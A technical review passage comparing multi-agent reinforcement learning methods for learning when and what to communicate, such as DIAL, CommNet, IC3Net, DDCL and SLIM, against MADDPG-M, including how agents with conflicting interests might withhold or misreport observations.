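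The 2018 tests also had only three agents. Unicasting gets much harder with more, because five agents have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways to fill the medium instead of 27. Gu and colleagues' five-agent experiments covered only broadcasting with permanently gifted agents. In *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) note that researchers have used only a few agents to test methods that pass on messages without merging them, including MADDPG-M.

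Agents in the six tasks can send messages without penalty, and the messages always arrive intact. In *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication*, Kontogiorgis and Bouroche distinguish noise in what agents observe from noise in the channel between them. Kilinc and Montana tested only the first kind, but cars that share observations by radio would have to deal with both.

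The second kind can greatly reduce performance. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), MADDPG agents with a communication channel did well when the channel worked perfectly but much worse under any restriction. Training with some messages missing might help, but agents generally learned better with 20% of messages missing than with higher rates such as 80%. MADDPG-M might be especially vulnerable because its action policies learn to rely completely on the medium.

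None of the agents had memory, although *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends using it. Memory could let an agent remember true landmark positions after it stops receiving them. It would matter more if observations were only occasionally wrong, because an agent could then compare several of them. Wang, Everett and How added memory to a multi-agent actor-critic method in *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* and report that their agents learned when to share missing observations.

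Kilinc and Montana also didn't compare MADDPG-M with agents that learn their own messages, although such methods already existed. In their seminar slides, they give reasons to expect two of these methods to perform poorly. They argue that DIAL, which they describe as using one-bit messages, suits problems that agents can solve with yes-or-no communication. They also question whether CommNet, which averages the messages of all the agents, would work when most of those messages are based on false observations. The objection to CommNet is plausible but not conclusive, because a misinformed agent could in principle learn to send a message that adds nothing to the average.

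## Other methods for learning when and what to share

MADDPG-M's agents rank themselves by willingness to share, send whole raw observations, keep each sharing decision for several steps during training, and learn these decisions from summed task reward. Other methods differ on each of these points. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) lists four problems in learning to communicate: composing messages, choosing when and with whom to communicate, combining incoming messages, and using them. MADDPG-M learns only the second and fourth, because its messages are raw observations and a fixed rule fills the medium. Most of the methods below learn what to put in a message, and several never decide whether to send one.

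### Passing gradients from receiver to sender

An agent can treat sending a message as another action and learn by trial and error which messages lead to higher reward. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) compares this approach, called RIAL, with DIAL, which trains the sender using gradients passed back from the receiver.

In DIAL, each agent's network outputs $Q$ values for its actions and also a message $z_i$, which is a real number during training. The message goes into the receiver's network at the next step. The receiver adjusts its weights to shrink the gap between its prediction $Q_j$ and the target $y_j$, as in ordinary Q-learning, and the adjustment continues backwards through the message into the sender's weights $\theta_i$:

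$$\frac{\partial\, (y_j - Q_j(o_j, z_i, a_j))^2}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The sender thus learns which change to its message would have made the receiver's prediction more accurate.

A made-up example shows why this helps. The sender observes a target on the left or right, and the receiver chooses a side, earning 1 if it is correct and −1 if not. At first the receiver picks sides at random, so every message leads to an average reward of zero and the sender learns nothing from trial and error. Now suppose the receiver's random initial weights make it predict a reward of $0.1z$ for going left and $-0.1z$ for going right, where $z$ is the message. Raising $z$ brings both predictions closer to the true rewards when the target is on the left, and lowering $z$ does so when it is on the right. So the sender starts to send high numbers for left and low ones for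 right before the team does better than chance. Foerster and colleagues explain RIAL's difficulties with a similar calculation.

Passing gradients from receivers back to senders helps agents escape the deadlock in which nobody sends useful messages because nobody acts on them, although a receiver must already respond at least slightly to messages for there to be any gradient. It also eases credit assignment, because the sender gets feedback from each receiver on each number it sends, rather than only one reward for the whole team. MACC also values messages by their effect on receivers, but it uses the receivers' action probabilities instead of gradients.

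One test was a riddle about prisoners in isolated cells. Each day a guard takes one of them to a room with a light switch, their only way to communicate. One of the prisoners must eventually announce that everyone has visited the room. With three prisoners, DIAL and RIAL both found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL did best, and RIAL agents that didn't share network weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In another task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging one bit per step. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn the task.

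DIAL needs messages that can vary continuously and a training program with access to every agent's network. When the task allows only one-bit messages, DIAL adds noise to the messages during training, squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, and rounds them to 0 or 1 after training. The noise pushes the messages towards 0 or 1, so rounding changes them little.

The same gradient can't train MADDPG-M's communication policies, because it can't pass through the step where the medium selects the highest willingness to share. DIAL avoids this problem because its agents learn what to send but not whether to send it.

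CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced in the same year, treats the whole team as one large network. Each of $N$ agents turns its observation into a list of numbers $h_j$, called a hidden state, and agent $i$ receives the average of the others' lists:

$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} h_j.$$

CommNet's agents can exchange information more than once before they act. In a simulated road junction, each car could see only the cells next to it, and an episode failed if any cars collided. With simple feed-forward networks, 2.2% of CommNet's episodes failed, compared with 15.8% when cars learned to communicate in discrete symbols by trial and error and 20.6% without communication. A single network that received every car's observation failed in 12.5%, so having all the information wasn't enough to learn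 to use it well, as in Kilinc and Montana's tests.

Kilinc and Montana doubted that averaging messages would work when most of them come from misinformed agents. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many of the cars' messages were close to zero, so agents can learn to add almost nothing to the average. This weakens the objection, but the cars' observations were all correct, so the experiment didn't test misinformed agents.

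### A shared memory that agents read and write

*Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-Driven Communication* (Pesce and Montana, 2019) replaces the channel with a shared memory, which somewhat resembles MADDPG-M's medium. The memory, $\mathbf{m}$, contains 200 numbers and belongs to no particular agent. At every step, each agent in turn reads the memory, updates it and chooses a movement.

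To read, an agent multiplies each number in the memory by a learned weight between 0 and 1. To write, it proposes new contents $\mathbf{u}_i$ and mixes them with the old:

$$\mathbf{m}' = \mathbf{g}_i \odot \mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{f}_i \odot \mathbf{m}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{f}_i$, also between 0 and 1, determine how much of the proposed value to add and how much of the old value to keep. If an entry is 0.8 and the agent proposes −0.2 with $g = 1$ and $f = 0.5$, the new entry is 0.2. One entry can therefore combine contributions from several agents and time steps, whereas a slot in MADDPG-M's medium holds one observation from one agent.

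Pesce and Montana compared this method with MADDPG, with CommNet and with MADDPG agents that received each other's raw observations. All the methods did about equally well on two simple navigation tasks, apart from a fifth one, MAAC, which did worse. These are the average rewards of two-agent teams on the other four tasks:

| Task | MADDPG | All observations | CommNet | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
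| Reach the landmarks at the same time | 75.83 | 192.92 | 188.02 | 92.90 |
| Reach them one after the other | 125.98 | 117.52 | 131.67 | 130.15 |
| Reach them together, then swap | 125.60 | 86.99 | 109.55 | 129.63 |
| Catch food together, avoid poison | 262.29 | 99.31 | 139.29 | 503.96 |

Agents did far better with raw observations than with the memory on the first task and far worse on the last. These results don't show which kind of message is better, because the memory also lets agents keep information from earlier steps. In the swapping task, for example, agents benefit from knowing whether they have already reached the first landmarks, which their current raw observations may not show.

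The method also only partly addresses credit assignment, because an agent gets no direct credit for writing something that helps only a teammate. In Pesce and Montana's pseudo-code, the replay buffer stores what each agent read as fixed numbers, so no gradient passes from the teammate that reads a message back to the agent that wrote it. The gradient for an agent's writing comes only from its own movement at that step, which also depends on what it wrote.

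Both the memory and the medium may need a central device when the agents are in use. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues consider central control of communication realistic in a warehouse but less so for a fleet of drones, because every agent needs a perfect connection to the centre.

### Gates, schedules and triggers

ATOC is the method closest to MADDPG-M in that its agents don't decide at every step whether to communicate. Jiang and Lu introduced it in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2018). Each agent has a gate, a small network that determines whether the agent needs to communicate. If so, the agent forms a group with other agents, and a recurrent network combines their encoded information. According to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the gate runs only once every $T$ steps, and the group stays together until the gate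 runs again.

ATOC's gate learns from the difference between the agents' $Q$ values with and without communication. If the critic predicts a return of 12 for a group that communicates and 11 for one that doesn't, the estimated value of communicating is 1. This difference estimates $\Delta_i$, the value of sharing defined earlier, and gives ATOC the direct comparison that MADDPG-M lacks. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on the critic's, and the estimate is close to zero while the receivers are still ignoring messages.

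I2C is another method with a learned gate. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) groups it with methods that use a threshold to label when agents should communicate, then train a yes-or-no classifier on the labels. The paper's own method uses an attention network to score each message between 0 and 1 and discards those below a preset threshold. A receiver can therefore get no messages, whereas MADDPG-M always fills every slot.

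SchedNet is the best comparison for testing whether it matters that MADDPG-M holds each choice of sender for several steps, because it ranks and trains its senders in much the same way but chooses again at every step. Its agents still learned to give the channel to the better-informed teammate, so holding the choice is not essential for learning whom to select, at least when the observations are correct.

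Event-triggered methods send messages when a condition is met rather than on a fixed schedule. In one version that Zhu and colleagues describe, an agent sends nothing when its new message would resemble its last one. The receiver can keep using the old message until it changes, whereas MADDPG-M's agents use a frozen medium for a fixed period. This would suit moving landmarks better than a fixed hold, because agents would send updates when they were needed. But a false observation that changed often would also trigger many messages.

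Sending less often also leaves room for longer messages. *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020) expresses this through the capacity of a channel with bandwidth $B$ and $K$ signal levels:

$$2B \log_2 K \geq n H(M),$$

where $n$ is the number of messages per second and $H(M)$ is the average information in each, in bits. A channel with $B = 100$ hertz and $K = 4$ carries at most 400 bits per second. That is enough for ten messages of 40 bits or one of 400.

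### Learning how precise a message should be

Agents can also save bandwidth by sending less precise messages when those are enough. *Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extends differentiable discrete communication learning (DDCL), a 2020 method that lets agents learn how many bits to use.

A digital channel carries whole numbers, and rounding a message to a whole number normally blocks the gradient. DDCL avoids this with noise that the sender and receiver share. Suppose the sender wants to transmit 0.6 and the channel divides the range from 0 to 1 into four bins, each 0.25 wide. Both agents generate the same random number, say 0.1. The sender adds it to get 0.7, which falls in the third bin, and sends that bin's number. The receiver takes the middle of the bin, 0.625, and subtracts 0.1 to get 0.525. If the random number had been −0.05, the sender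 would have chosen the same bin, but the receiver would have got 0.675.

The result is the original number plus an error that is at most half a bin and doesn't depend on the original number. For training, the channel therefore just adds noise. If the sender raises its number by 0.01, the receiver's number goes up by 0.01 on average, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

The agents also pay for length. Kapoor and colleagues use a code in which larger numbers take more bits and zero means no message. For a number $z$ and a bin width of $\delta$, the penalty is proportional to

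$$\log_2\left(\frac{2|z|}{\delta} + 1\right),$$

which is an upper bound on the expected length. With $\delta = 0.25$, sending 0 costs nothing, 0.6 costs about 2.5 bits and 10 costs about 6.3. Silence is thus the cheapest message, and agents don't need a separate gate to choose it.

In a demonstration, a speaker told a listener which cell of an eight-by-eight grid to go to. The goal was one of six cells, the most common occurring 51.5% of the time and the rarest 0.3%. The listener always reached the goal. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal, 15.98 for the rarest, and 4.75 overall. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with a fixed-length code that needs 6 bits to name any of the 64 cells, but a fixed-length code for the six goals that occur would need only 3. The best possible code would average about 1.81 bits. The agents learned to use fewer bits for common goals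 than for rare ones, but their code was not very efficient, partly because they had only 52 episodes to practise the rarest goal.

The penalty can also be too high. According to the paper's text, a penalty weight of 0.008 cut the success rate to 55%, although a figure caption gives perfect success up to that weight.

Kapoor and colleagues then added DDCL to four existing communication methods and tested them on a road junction with up to 20 cars, a hunting task and simulated football. DDCL reduced the bits sent by a factor of ten or more, usually with little or no loss of performance. In one football task, it raised the success rate of IC3Net, which has its own learned gate, by 467%. However, many of the confidence intervals on the hardest tasks are wide. A general-purpose transformer network with DDCL did about as well as the more specialised designs.

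The receivers' gradients train the sender to include useful information, and the penalty trains it to leave out the rest, without a slower policy for communication. In the landmark task, misinformed agents might therefore learn to send zero, though nobody seems to have tested this. The shared noise is a practical obstacle because every sender and receiver must stay synchronised.

### Separate networks for messages and movements

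In CommNet, an agent's hidden state serves as both its message and the basis for its action, so shrinking the message to save bandwidth also shrinks the state the agent uses to choose its action. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil et al., 2026) separates these two roles in a method called SLIM.

A SLIM agent first encodes its observation as a fairly long list of numbers. One branch passes the full list to the action network, and another compresses it into a short message, which the agent broadcasts to everyone. Each receiver uses an attention network to weigh the messages by sender and time, and chooses its action in the same step. In tasks where the past matters, agents also keep a record of all messages so far.

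In SLIM, every agent broadcasts at every step, and one loss function trains the encoders, the attention network and the action network together. Despite the paper's title, this is not the separation found in MADDPG-M, because SLIM has no communication policy that decides whether to share, no slower timescale and no second reward.

To compare methods fairly, Canesse and colleagues define a bandwidth limit $\beta$:

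$$\sigma k d \leq \beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team that receives each message, $k$ the number of exchanges per step and $d$ the number of values in a message. An agent that sends 64 values once to everyone uses the same bandwidth as one that sends 64 values twice to half the team. These are the results with $\beta = 64$:

| Task and measure | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
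|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, medium (steps, lower is better) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Road junction, easy (% success) | 31.2 | 85.8 | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99.3 |
| Road junction, medium (% success) | 77.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Navigation (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | – | 0.81 |

Of the competing methods, TarMAC is the closest to SLIM in design because it also has a separate pathway for messages, but its messages arrive one step late. With 20 agents in the navigation task, TarMAC scored 0.02 and SLIM scored 0.95. When Canesse and colleagues reduced $\beta$ step by step from 64 to 1, SLIM lost a little performance on the road junction, while most of the other methods lost much more. Each average comes from four training runs. SLIM had some advantage from tuning, because they ran a new search for training settings only for SLIM and, on the road junction, for CommFormer.

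SLIM would be a useful comparison for MADDPG-M on the noisy landmark tasks. A SLIM agent receives messages from all the others, but unlike Kilinc and Montana's all-observation agents, it has an attention network that can learn to give more weight to the gifted agent. If SLIM succeeded in the dynamic broadcast task, there would be much less reason for a separate communication policy when bandwidth is plentiful. SLIM's experiments so far don't test this, because the agents' observations in all of them are incomplete but correct.

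### Asking for part of an observation

In HiComm, the receiver asks a teammate about a topic instead of waiting for an offer. In the simulated cyberattack, the topic is one of nine parts of a network, each with room for 16 computers. The teammate replies with one entry from its observation. The entry consists of five numbers about one computer, such as the level of access the attackers have gained.

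HiComm uses little bandwidth because its replies are small. With a centralised critic, each HiComm agent received 7.7 kilobytes per episode, compared with 36.8 for CACOM and 134.2 for T2MAC, which both send learned messages, and 8,420.6 when agents received everything. HiComm also scored higher than both CACOM and T2MAC in nine out of ten comparisons across the cyberattack, StarCraft and football tasks. The exception was the cyberattack task with decentralised critics, where HiComm scored 1,527, T2MAC scored 1,623, and a simple method that broadcasts compressed observations scored 1,603.

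Zhao and colleagues then changed one part of HiComm at a time. These are the scores on the cyberattack:

| Version | Centralised critic | Decentralised critics |
|---|---|---|
| HiComm | 1,941 | 1,527 |
| A small network encodes the chosen entry | 1,544 | 844 |
| A network encodes everything the sender knows about the computers | 1,109 | 961 |
| One choice among all 144 places, without topics | 690 | 1,381 |
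| No task gradient for the communication networks | 864 | 1,331 |
| No communication | 990 | 1,436 |

The second row is the most direct evidence for raw observations. The small network turns five numbers into eight and back into five, so it has enough capacity to pass the entry on almost unchanged. So the loss probably comes from the difficulty of learning a code and how to interpret it at the same time. But the table has no error bars and covers only one task.

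HiComm normally trains its sharing decisions with two signals. The task gradient passes through the agents' discrete choices using the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, and an extra term encourages receivers to ask for things that the teammate knows and they don't. With only the extra term (fifth row), the agents did worse than without any communication, so new information is evidently not the same as useful information. The difference would probably be even greater in the landmark task, where a teammate's false positions are just as new to the receiver as true ones.

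HiComm makes these choices at every step and trains them together with the action policy, so it doesn't need a slower level either. But it benefits from a gradient from the receiver's action back to the choice of message, which MADDPG-M lacks because it treats the medium as part of the environment. If a designer wants to keep the medium outside the gradient, or can't connect the agents' networks during training, a communication policy has to learn from reward, and the hold may still help.

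### Raw observations or learned messages?

The best argument for sharing raw observations is that their meaning doesn't change during training. A landmark's position means the same thing in the first episode as in the last, so receivers can start learning to use it before the agents have learned when to share it. MADDPG-M's intrinsic reward depends on this fixed meaning, and the training program couldn't compute it if the agents were inventing their own code. People can also read a raw observation and check whether it was true, which would matter after an accident between two cars. A new teammate can understand it without having trained with the others.

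Learned messages can be much shorter than observations, and the sender can do work that every receiver would otherwise have to repeat. In the landmark task, a sender could add its own position to the relative positions of the three landmarks and send the six resulting coordinates instead of an observation of probably 14 numbers. This would save more than half the bandwidth and spare the receivers part of the conversion.

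Learned messages can also combine several sources. A CommNet-style average works like a vote count, so it could show whether the three moderately reliable teammates in the earlier example agreed. A medium with one slot per agent can't do this.

HiComm sends only a small part of an observation in its raw form, which suggests that agents need not choose between sharing a whole observation and sharing none of it. In the landmark task, an agent could share only its own position and the landmarks' relative positions, eight numbers in all. This would be easy to add to MADDPG-M, although the designer would have to know which numbers matter.

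### Which comparisons are missing

None of the three methods from 2025 and 2026 has been compared directly with MADDPG-M, and none of their experiments involves agents whose observations are mostly false. Pesce and Montana didn't compare their method with MADDPG-M either, although Montana had helped develop it.

The newer methods are also hard to compare with one another. DDCL and SLIM were both tested on the road-junction and hunting tasks, but Kapoor and colleagues count bits and report success rates for hunting, whereas Canesse and colleagues count unrounded numbers and report the number of steps. Results for the same method can vary between papers. CommNet's cars crossed the junction safely 90% of the time without vision in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' experiments, but at most 77% of the time in the more recent ones, possibly because the settings differ.

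A fair test would run several of these methods on the noisy landmark tasks with the same bandwidth, and would vary the hold length separately from the type of message. The methods differ in too many ways at once for their published scores to show which feature matters:

| Method | Who decides whether to share | What the agents send | How often | What trains the decision or message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
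| DIAL | Nobody, agents always send | Learned numbers, rounded to bits in use | Every step | Gradient of the receiver's prediction error |
| CommNet | Nobody, agents always send | Hidden states, which the network averages | Once or more per step | Gradient through the whole team's network |
| Shared memory | Nobody, agents take turns to write | Learned updates to the memory | Every step | Critic's gradient through the writer's own movement |
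| ATOC | A gate in each agent | Encoded observations and intentions | One decision every $T$ steps | Difference in $Q$ values with and without communication |
| SchedNet | Senders, ranked by weight | Short encoded observations | Every step | Critic trained on task reward |
| DDCL | The sender, by choosing a length | Learned messages of variable length | Every step | Receiver's gradient and a penalty for length |
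| SLIM | Nobody, agents always send | Short encoded observations | Every step | Same task loss as the action policy |
| HiComm | The receiver | One entry of a raw observation | Every step | Task gradient and a term for new information |
| MADDPG-M | Senders, ranked by willingness | A whole raw observation | Every $C$ steps in training, every step in use | Critic trained on task reward summed over a hold |

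## Sharing between agents with different interests

In a partially observable Markov game, each agent can have its own reward, so sharing an observation that helps the receiver may lower the sender's reward or leave it unchanged. Kilinc and Montana tested MADDPG-M only on tasks where agents gain from helping one another. If the agents competed for a single landmark, an agent that knew the landmark's true position would attract rivals to it by broadcasting that position.

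When agents have different interests, the value of sharing an observation must be calculated separately for each agent. Suppose one driver knows where the free parking spaces are and another is still searching. The first driver loses nothing by telling the second if there are two spaces, but may lose the space if there is only one. One car gets parked whichever driver takes that space, so a reward based on the total number of parked cars would not reflect the first driver's loss.

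Sharing more information harms nobody when agents have a common goal. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026) explain in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* that it can harm one agent or even all of them when their goals differ. They study a sender that commits to a rule for choosing messages and announces the rule to the receiver. The sender's best rule reveals everything if the two have identical payoffs, and nothing if one always gains what the other loses.

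Between these extremes, the sender may do best by mixing true and false reports. In an invented example, a target is on the left 30% of the time. The receiver wants to choose the correct side, but the sender always wants it to go left. Without messages, the receiver always goes right, and with honest messages it goes left 30% of the time. If the sender instead reports "left" whenever the target is on the left and in three-sevenths of the cases when it is on the right, the report "left" is correct half the time. A receiver that breaks ties in the sender's favour will then follow the report. It goes left 60% of the time but chooses the correct side 70% of the time, the same as if it had ignored the sender.

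*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses a sender that learns from reward instead of committing to a rule. The sender observes a number $x$ and wants the receiver to choose $x + b$, while the receiver wants to choose $x$. With $b = 0$, every stable outcome in the baseline setting achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communicating. With $b > 0$, no message policy is stable. In simulations, the sender used one message for all high values and kept changing how it exaggerated the low ones. Its messages still conveyed a lot about $x$, and both agents earned more than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory. However, the receiver in this model always knows the sender's current policy, unlike the receivers in MADDPG-M.

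### A gate trained on each agent's own reward

*Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduces IC3Net, which lets agents stop communicating when communication lowers their own reward. IC3Net builds on CommNet, whose agents always send their hidden states and learn from a reward averaged across agents.

Each IC3Net agent has a recurrent network, so its hidden state $h_j$ can summarise past observations and messages as well as the current ones. A small gate network uses this state to choose whether the agent will communicate at the next step:

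$$g_j^{t+1} = f^g(h_j^t), \qquad g_j^{t+1} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Agent $j$ then receives the average of the other agents' gated states,

$$\bar{h}_j^{t+1} = \frac{1}{N-1}\, W \sum_{k \neq j} g_k^{t+1} h_k^{t+1},$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. The agent adds this message to its encoded observation and uses the sum to update its hidden state, from which it chooses its action. If two teammates have 0.6 and 0.2 in some entry of their states, the average is 0.4 when both gates are open. If the second teammate closes its gate, the average is 0.3, because the formula still divides by two.

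The gate makes a yes-or-no choice, so IC3Net trains it by trial and error with an algorithm called REINFORCE. During training, the agent draws each choice at random using the gate's current probabilities. It then adjusts the gate's weights $\theta$ according to the return that followed. In its basic form, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_j \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(g_j^t \mid h_j^{t-1})\, R_j^t\right],$$

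where $R_j^t$ is agent $j$'s own return from step $t$ onwards. If an agent tends to earn more after closing its gate than after opening it, it learns to close it more often. The agents learn their movements with REINFORCE too. Unlike MADDPG-M, IC3Net has no slower timescale for communication and doesn't compare agents to select a sender.

### How predators and prey use the gate

Singh and colleagues studied the gate in a game where predators with a limited view search a grid for a prey that can't move. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, where it stays. Its reward from then on depends on how many predators have arrived:

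| Setting | One predator at the prey | Two predators | Three predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 each | 0.10 each | 0.15 each |
| Mixed | 0.05 each | 0.05 each | 0.05 each |
| Competitive | 0.05 | 0.025 each | 0.017 each |

(Singh and colleagues also give a general formula, which would make the mixed reward zero, but they describe it as 0.05.)

The prey was a learning agent too, with a gate of its own. It earned 0.05 per step until a predator reached it, and nothing afterwards. On a five-by-five grid, the agents learned the following behaviour:

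- **Cooperative predators** kept their gates open almost all the time, because each new arrival raised everyone's reward.
- **Mixed predators** communicated only some of the time. A predator at the prey neither gains nor loses when another arrives.
- **Competitive predators** rarely communicated, and stopped once they reached the prey. Before then, communicating could help them search faster. Afterwards, it could attract a second predator and halve the first one's reward.
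- **The prey** learned to stay silent in all three settings, since revealing its location would end its reward sooner. This took longer in the cooperative setting because the prey shared its network weights with the predators, which were learning to communicate.

This is good evidence that agents can learn from their own rewards when to stay silent, but the evidence that the gate improves performance is weaker. In the mixed setting on a 20-by-20 grid, ten predators took an average of 52.4 steps with IC3Net, 76.5 with CommNet and 75.0 with individual rewards but no communication. When Singh and colleagues kept individual rewards but fixed the gate open, the predators took 50.24 steps, so the improvement over CommNet came from individual rewards rather than the learned gate.

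The same applies to the road junction, where Singh and colleagues kept the communication gate open throughout. At medium difficulty, cars succeeded in 89.3% of episodes with IC3Net and 54.3% with CommNet. Individual rewards can evidently help with credit assignment even when agents have no reason to withhold anything.

### Should cooperative agents always communicate?

Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks. In their preliminary tests on such tasks, agents almost always needed to communicate, and they learned faster when the gate didn't have to be trained.

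Sharing freely among cooperative agents is reasonable in predator–prey and the road junction, where observations are incomplete but correct. It is riskier when observations can be misleading. The noisy landmark tasks are also cooperative, but a misinformed agent should usually not share its observation. Kilinc and Montana's all-observation agents did badly when the gifted agent changed, even though all the agents had the same goal.

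IC3Net's agents send learned hidden states instead of raw observations, so even with the gate fixed open, a misinformed agent could learn to send numbers close to zero, as CommNet's cars often did. The agent would need some sign that its observation was unreliable, whether it learned to do this or to close a gate. With a gate, it has to learn only one yes-or-no choice, but REINFORCE may learn that choice slowly from a noisy reward. Testing IC3Net on the landmark tasks with the gate learned and with it fixed open would show whether the simpler choice outweighs the slower learning, but there seems to be no such test.

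### Senders with nothing to gain

Some agents gain nothing from either sharing or withholding what they observe. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) studies this case in its "observer" task. Agent A can see where a reward is buried on a four-by-four grid, but it can't move and always earns nothing. Agent B can move and dig, but it can't see the reward. B earns 1 for digging in the right place and loses 0.01 for any other action. Each agent can send one of 20 messages per step.

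If A treats a message as an ordinary action, it can't learn what to send, because every message brings it the same return of zero. Yoshida and Taniguchi therefore train messages with a separate objective based on "collective predictive coding" (CPC). With $\mathbf{z}$ for everyone's messages, agent $i$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_i(o_i \mid \mathbf{z})\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,Q_i(z_i \mid o_i)\; \|\; P(z_i)\,\right].$$

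The first term is high when the agent can reconstruct its own observation from the messages, so A learns to send messages that identify the reward's location. The second term keeps the agent's choice of messages close to a fixed distribution, here a uniform one. There are more messages than cells, so A can use a different message for each cell. B then learns from its own reward how to act on the messages.

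Yoshida and Taniguchi ran each condition ten times for three million steps. The CPC agents earned more reward and finished sooner than both agents without communication and agents that learned messages as actions. Replacing the CPC messages with random or blank ones after training significantly reduced performance, so B was using the CPC messages.

They also tested a simpler task where two agents choose left or right and only one observes the correct side. Each earns 1 for a correct choice and loses 0.1 for a wrong one. Without communication, the uninformed agent can average only 0.45, for a combined reward of 1.45. Agents that learned messages as actions did no better than agents without communication, whereas the CPC agents came close to the maximum of 2. When both agents had to be correct to earn the reward, learning messages as actions also worked, though more slowly and less well than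 CPC. This suggests that the lack of an incentive to communicate was the main obstacle in the first version.

CPC avoids the incentive problem by training the sender on an objective other than its reward. But an agent's owner could switch that objective off if they had to pay for the messages. Yoshida and Taniguchi also assume that the agents aren't in direct competition. If they were, a prey trained this way would learn to reveal its location to its predators. The objective also doesn't distinguish true observations from false ones, so a misinformed agent in the landmark task would learn to report the wrong positions it observed.

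MADDPG-M might solve the observer task for a different reason, judging from its selection rule. A's accumulated reward is always zero, so its willingness gets no useful training. But B earns more when the medium holds A's observation, so B could learn to lower its own willingness until A's observation was selected. This would be difficult if A's willingness were close to zero.

### Making it worthwhile to take part

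Agents that can refuse to share need to gain from taking part. Shao, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, express this as a condition for each participant. Their agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards, like shoppers trying products, and each agent decides which options it is willing to share results about. An agent's regret $R_m$ is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. The agent should take part only if

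$$R_m - \text{Com}_m + \text{Cost}_m \leq R_{\text{alone}},$$

where $\text{Com}_m$ is the compensation it receives for its own results, $\text{Cost}_m$ is what it pays for other agents' results, and $R_{\text{alone}}$ is its regret when learning alone. If an agent would have a regret of 100 alone but 120 in the group, and pays 10 for information, it needs at least 30 in compensation.

An agent that shares its results can end up worse off because the group relies on it. If only one agent is willing to share results about a poor option, it has to try that option more often than it would alone. Shao and colleagues therefore compensate agents for an upper estimate of the reward they lost with each poor choice, and charge for shared results at a rate based on a lower estimate.

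In simulations with ten options and a million steps, some agents did worse in the group than alone when there were no payments, especially if few agents took part or few would share results about the best options. With payments, even the worst-off agent did better than alone, but the organiser paid out more than it collected until there were about 4,000 agents. The model assumes that agents report their results truthfully.

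Payments can achieve what messages alone can't. Garrido-Merchán uses the game of chicken to show this limit of communication. Each agent prefers to hold its course while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither does. A shared random signal can help them take turns, which raises their expected total from 9.33 to 10.5. Full cooperation would give them 12, but no message protocol can recover the remaining 1.5 unless the rewards change.

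A payment could also make competitive predators share. Suppose one of two predators has reached the prey and earns 0.05 per step, while the other is still searching and loses 0.05. If the first reveals the prey's location, both eventually earn 0.025, so the first loses 0.025 per step and the second gains 0.075. If the second then pays the first 0.05 per step, each is better off by 0.025 per step than it was before sharing. Payment should depend on the second predator reaching the prey, because paying for every message would also reward false ones. Garrido-Merchán similarly points out that a mediator who collects reports has to give agents an incentive to report truthfully.

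### Willingness as a strategy

There seem to be no experiments with MADDPG-M under conflicting interests, so this example is reasoned from its rules. Suppose agent 3 receives a reward of 2 per step when its rivals stay away from its landmark and 1 when they crowd it. Suppose it also has false positions that would send them elsewhere. Over a five-step hold, its accumulated reward is 10 if the medium holds these false positions and 5 if it holds true ones. Its communication policy should therefore learn to output a willingness close to 1. The false positions would then fill the medium even if an honest agent with accurate observations output a slightly lower willingness, such as 0.9.

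An agent faces no penalty for stating a high willingness, so the honest agents can respond by raising theirs. Every agent's willingness may then end up close to 1, so that small differences decide who fills the medium and willingness has little connection to accuracy. In unicasting, agent 3 could even state a high willingness towards a rival and a low one towards an ally.

The receivers have little protection, because their intrinsic reward doesn't teach them to distrust the sender. But MADDPG-M transmits raw observations, so an agent that follows the protocol can choose when to offer a false observation but can't invent one.

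Agents using the medium also can't reliably keep their observations secret, unlike the prey in IC3Net, which can. If the prey stated a willingness of 0.1 and every predator learned to state less, the medium would broadcast the prey's observation.

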